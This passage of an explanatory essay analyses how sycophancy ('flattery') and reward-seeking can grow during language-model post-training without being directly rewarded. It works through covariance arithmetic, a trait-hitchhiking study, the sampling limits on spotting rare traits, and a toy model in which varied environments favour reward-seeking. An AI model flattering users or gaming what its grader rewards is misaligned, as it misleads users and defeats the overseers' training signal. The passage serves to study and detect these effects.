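Flattery starts at 40%. The average of ω · s is 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.44 and the average of ω is 1, so the covariance is 0.44 − 0.40 = 0.04, and flattery rises to 44%. It rises because flattering answers happened to be correct more often, even though nobody rewarded flattery itself. If training continued in the same way until every answer was correct, flattery would reach 60% and stop there. If flattery had been equally common among right and wrong answers, it would have stayed at 40%.

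*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* includes a small artificial problem in which the researchers can list every prompt and answer. They keep the reward for each answer fixed and change only which answers have a given trait. The reward curve is the same in every run, but the trait changes differently. The reward curve alone therefore can't show whether an unwanted trait is growing.

In a problem this small, adding up the covariances reproduces the observed trait level exactly, because the equation is an identity. The match confirms that the arithmetic is right, but it does not show that the equation can predict what a model will do after many more updates. To predict that, researchers also have to predict how ω will change.

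In a large model, the covariance has to be estimated from sampled answers, which is hard for rare traits. If a trait appears in 1% of answers, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten examples and has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. A rise from 1% to 1.2% would be too small to detect in a sample that size, but many such rises in a row would make a rare fault common.

The formula is more useful when training has several rewards. For small updates, their effects on ω approximately add, so the covariance splits into one part for each reward. In the ChatGPT example with invented numbers, the main reward contributed −0.8 points and user ratings contributed +0.4. Tracking these parts during training could have shown OpenAI that user ratings were pushing towards flattery even while flattery was still falling overall, but only if someone had already decided to measure flattery.

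More varied training may also favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a post with a mathematical toy model, finds that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very unlikely at the start. For example, if 1,000 updates are spread over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works in only one kind is reinforced by about 10 of them, while working out what the grader rewards could be reinforced by all 1,000. This is a hypothesis from a simple model, but it complicates the usual advice to train on more varied environments, since reward-seeking may succeed in all of them.
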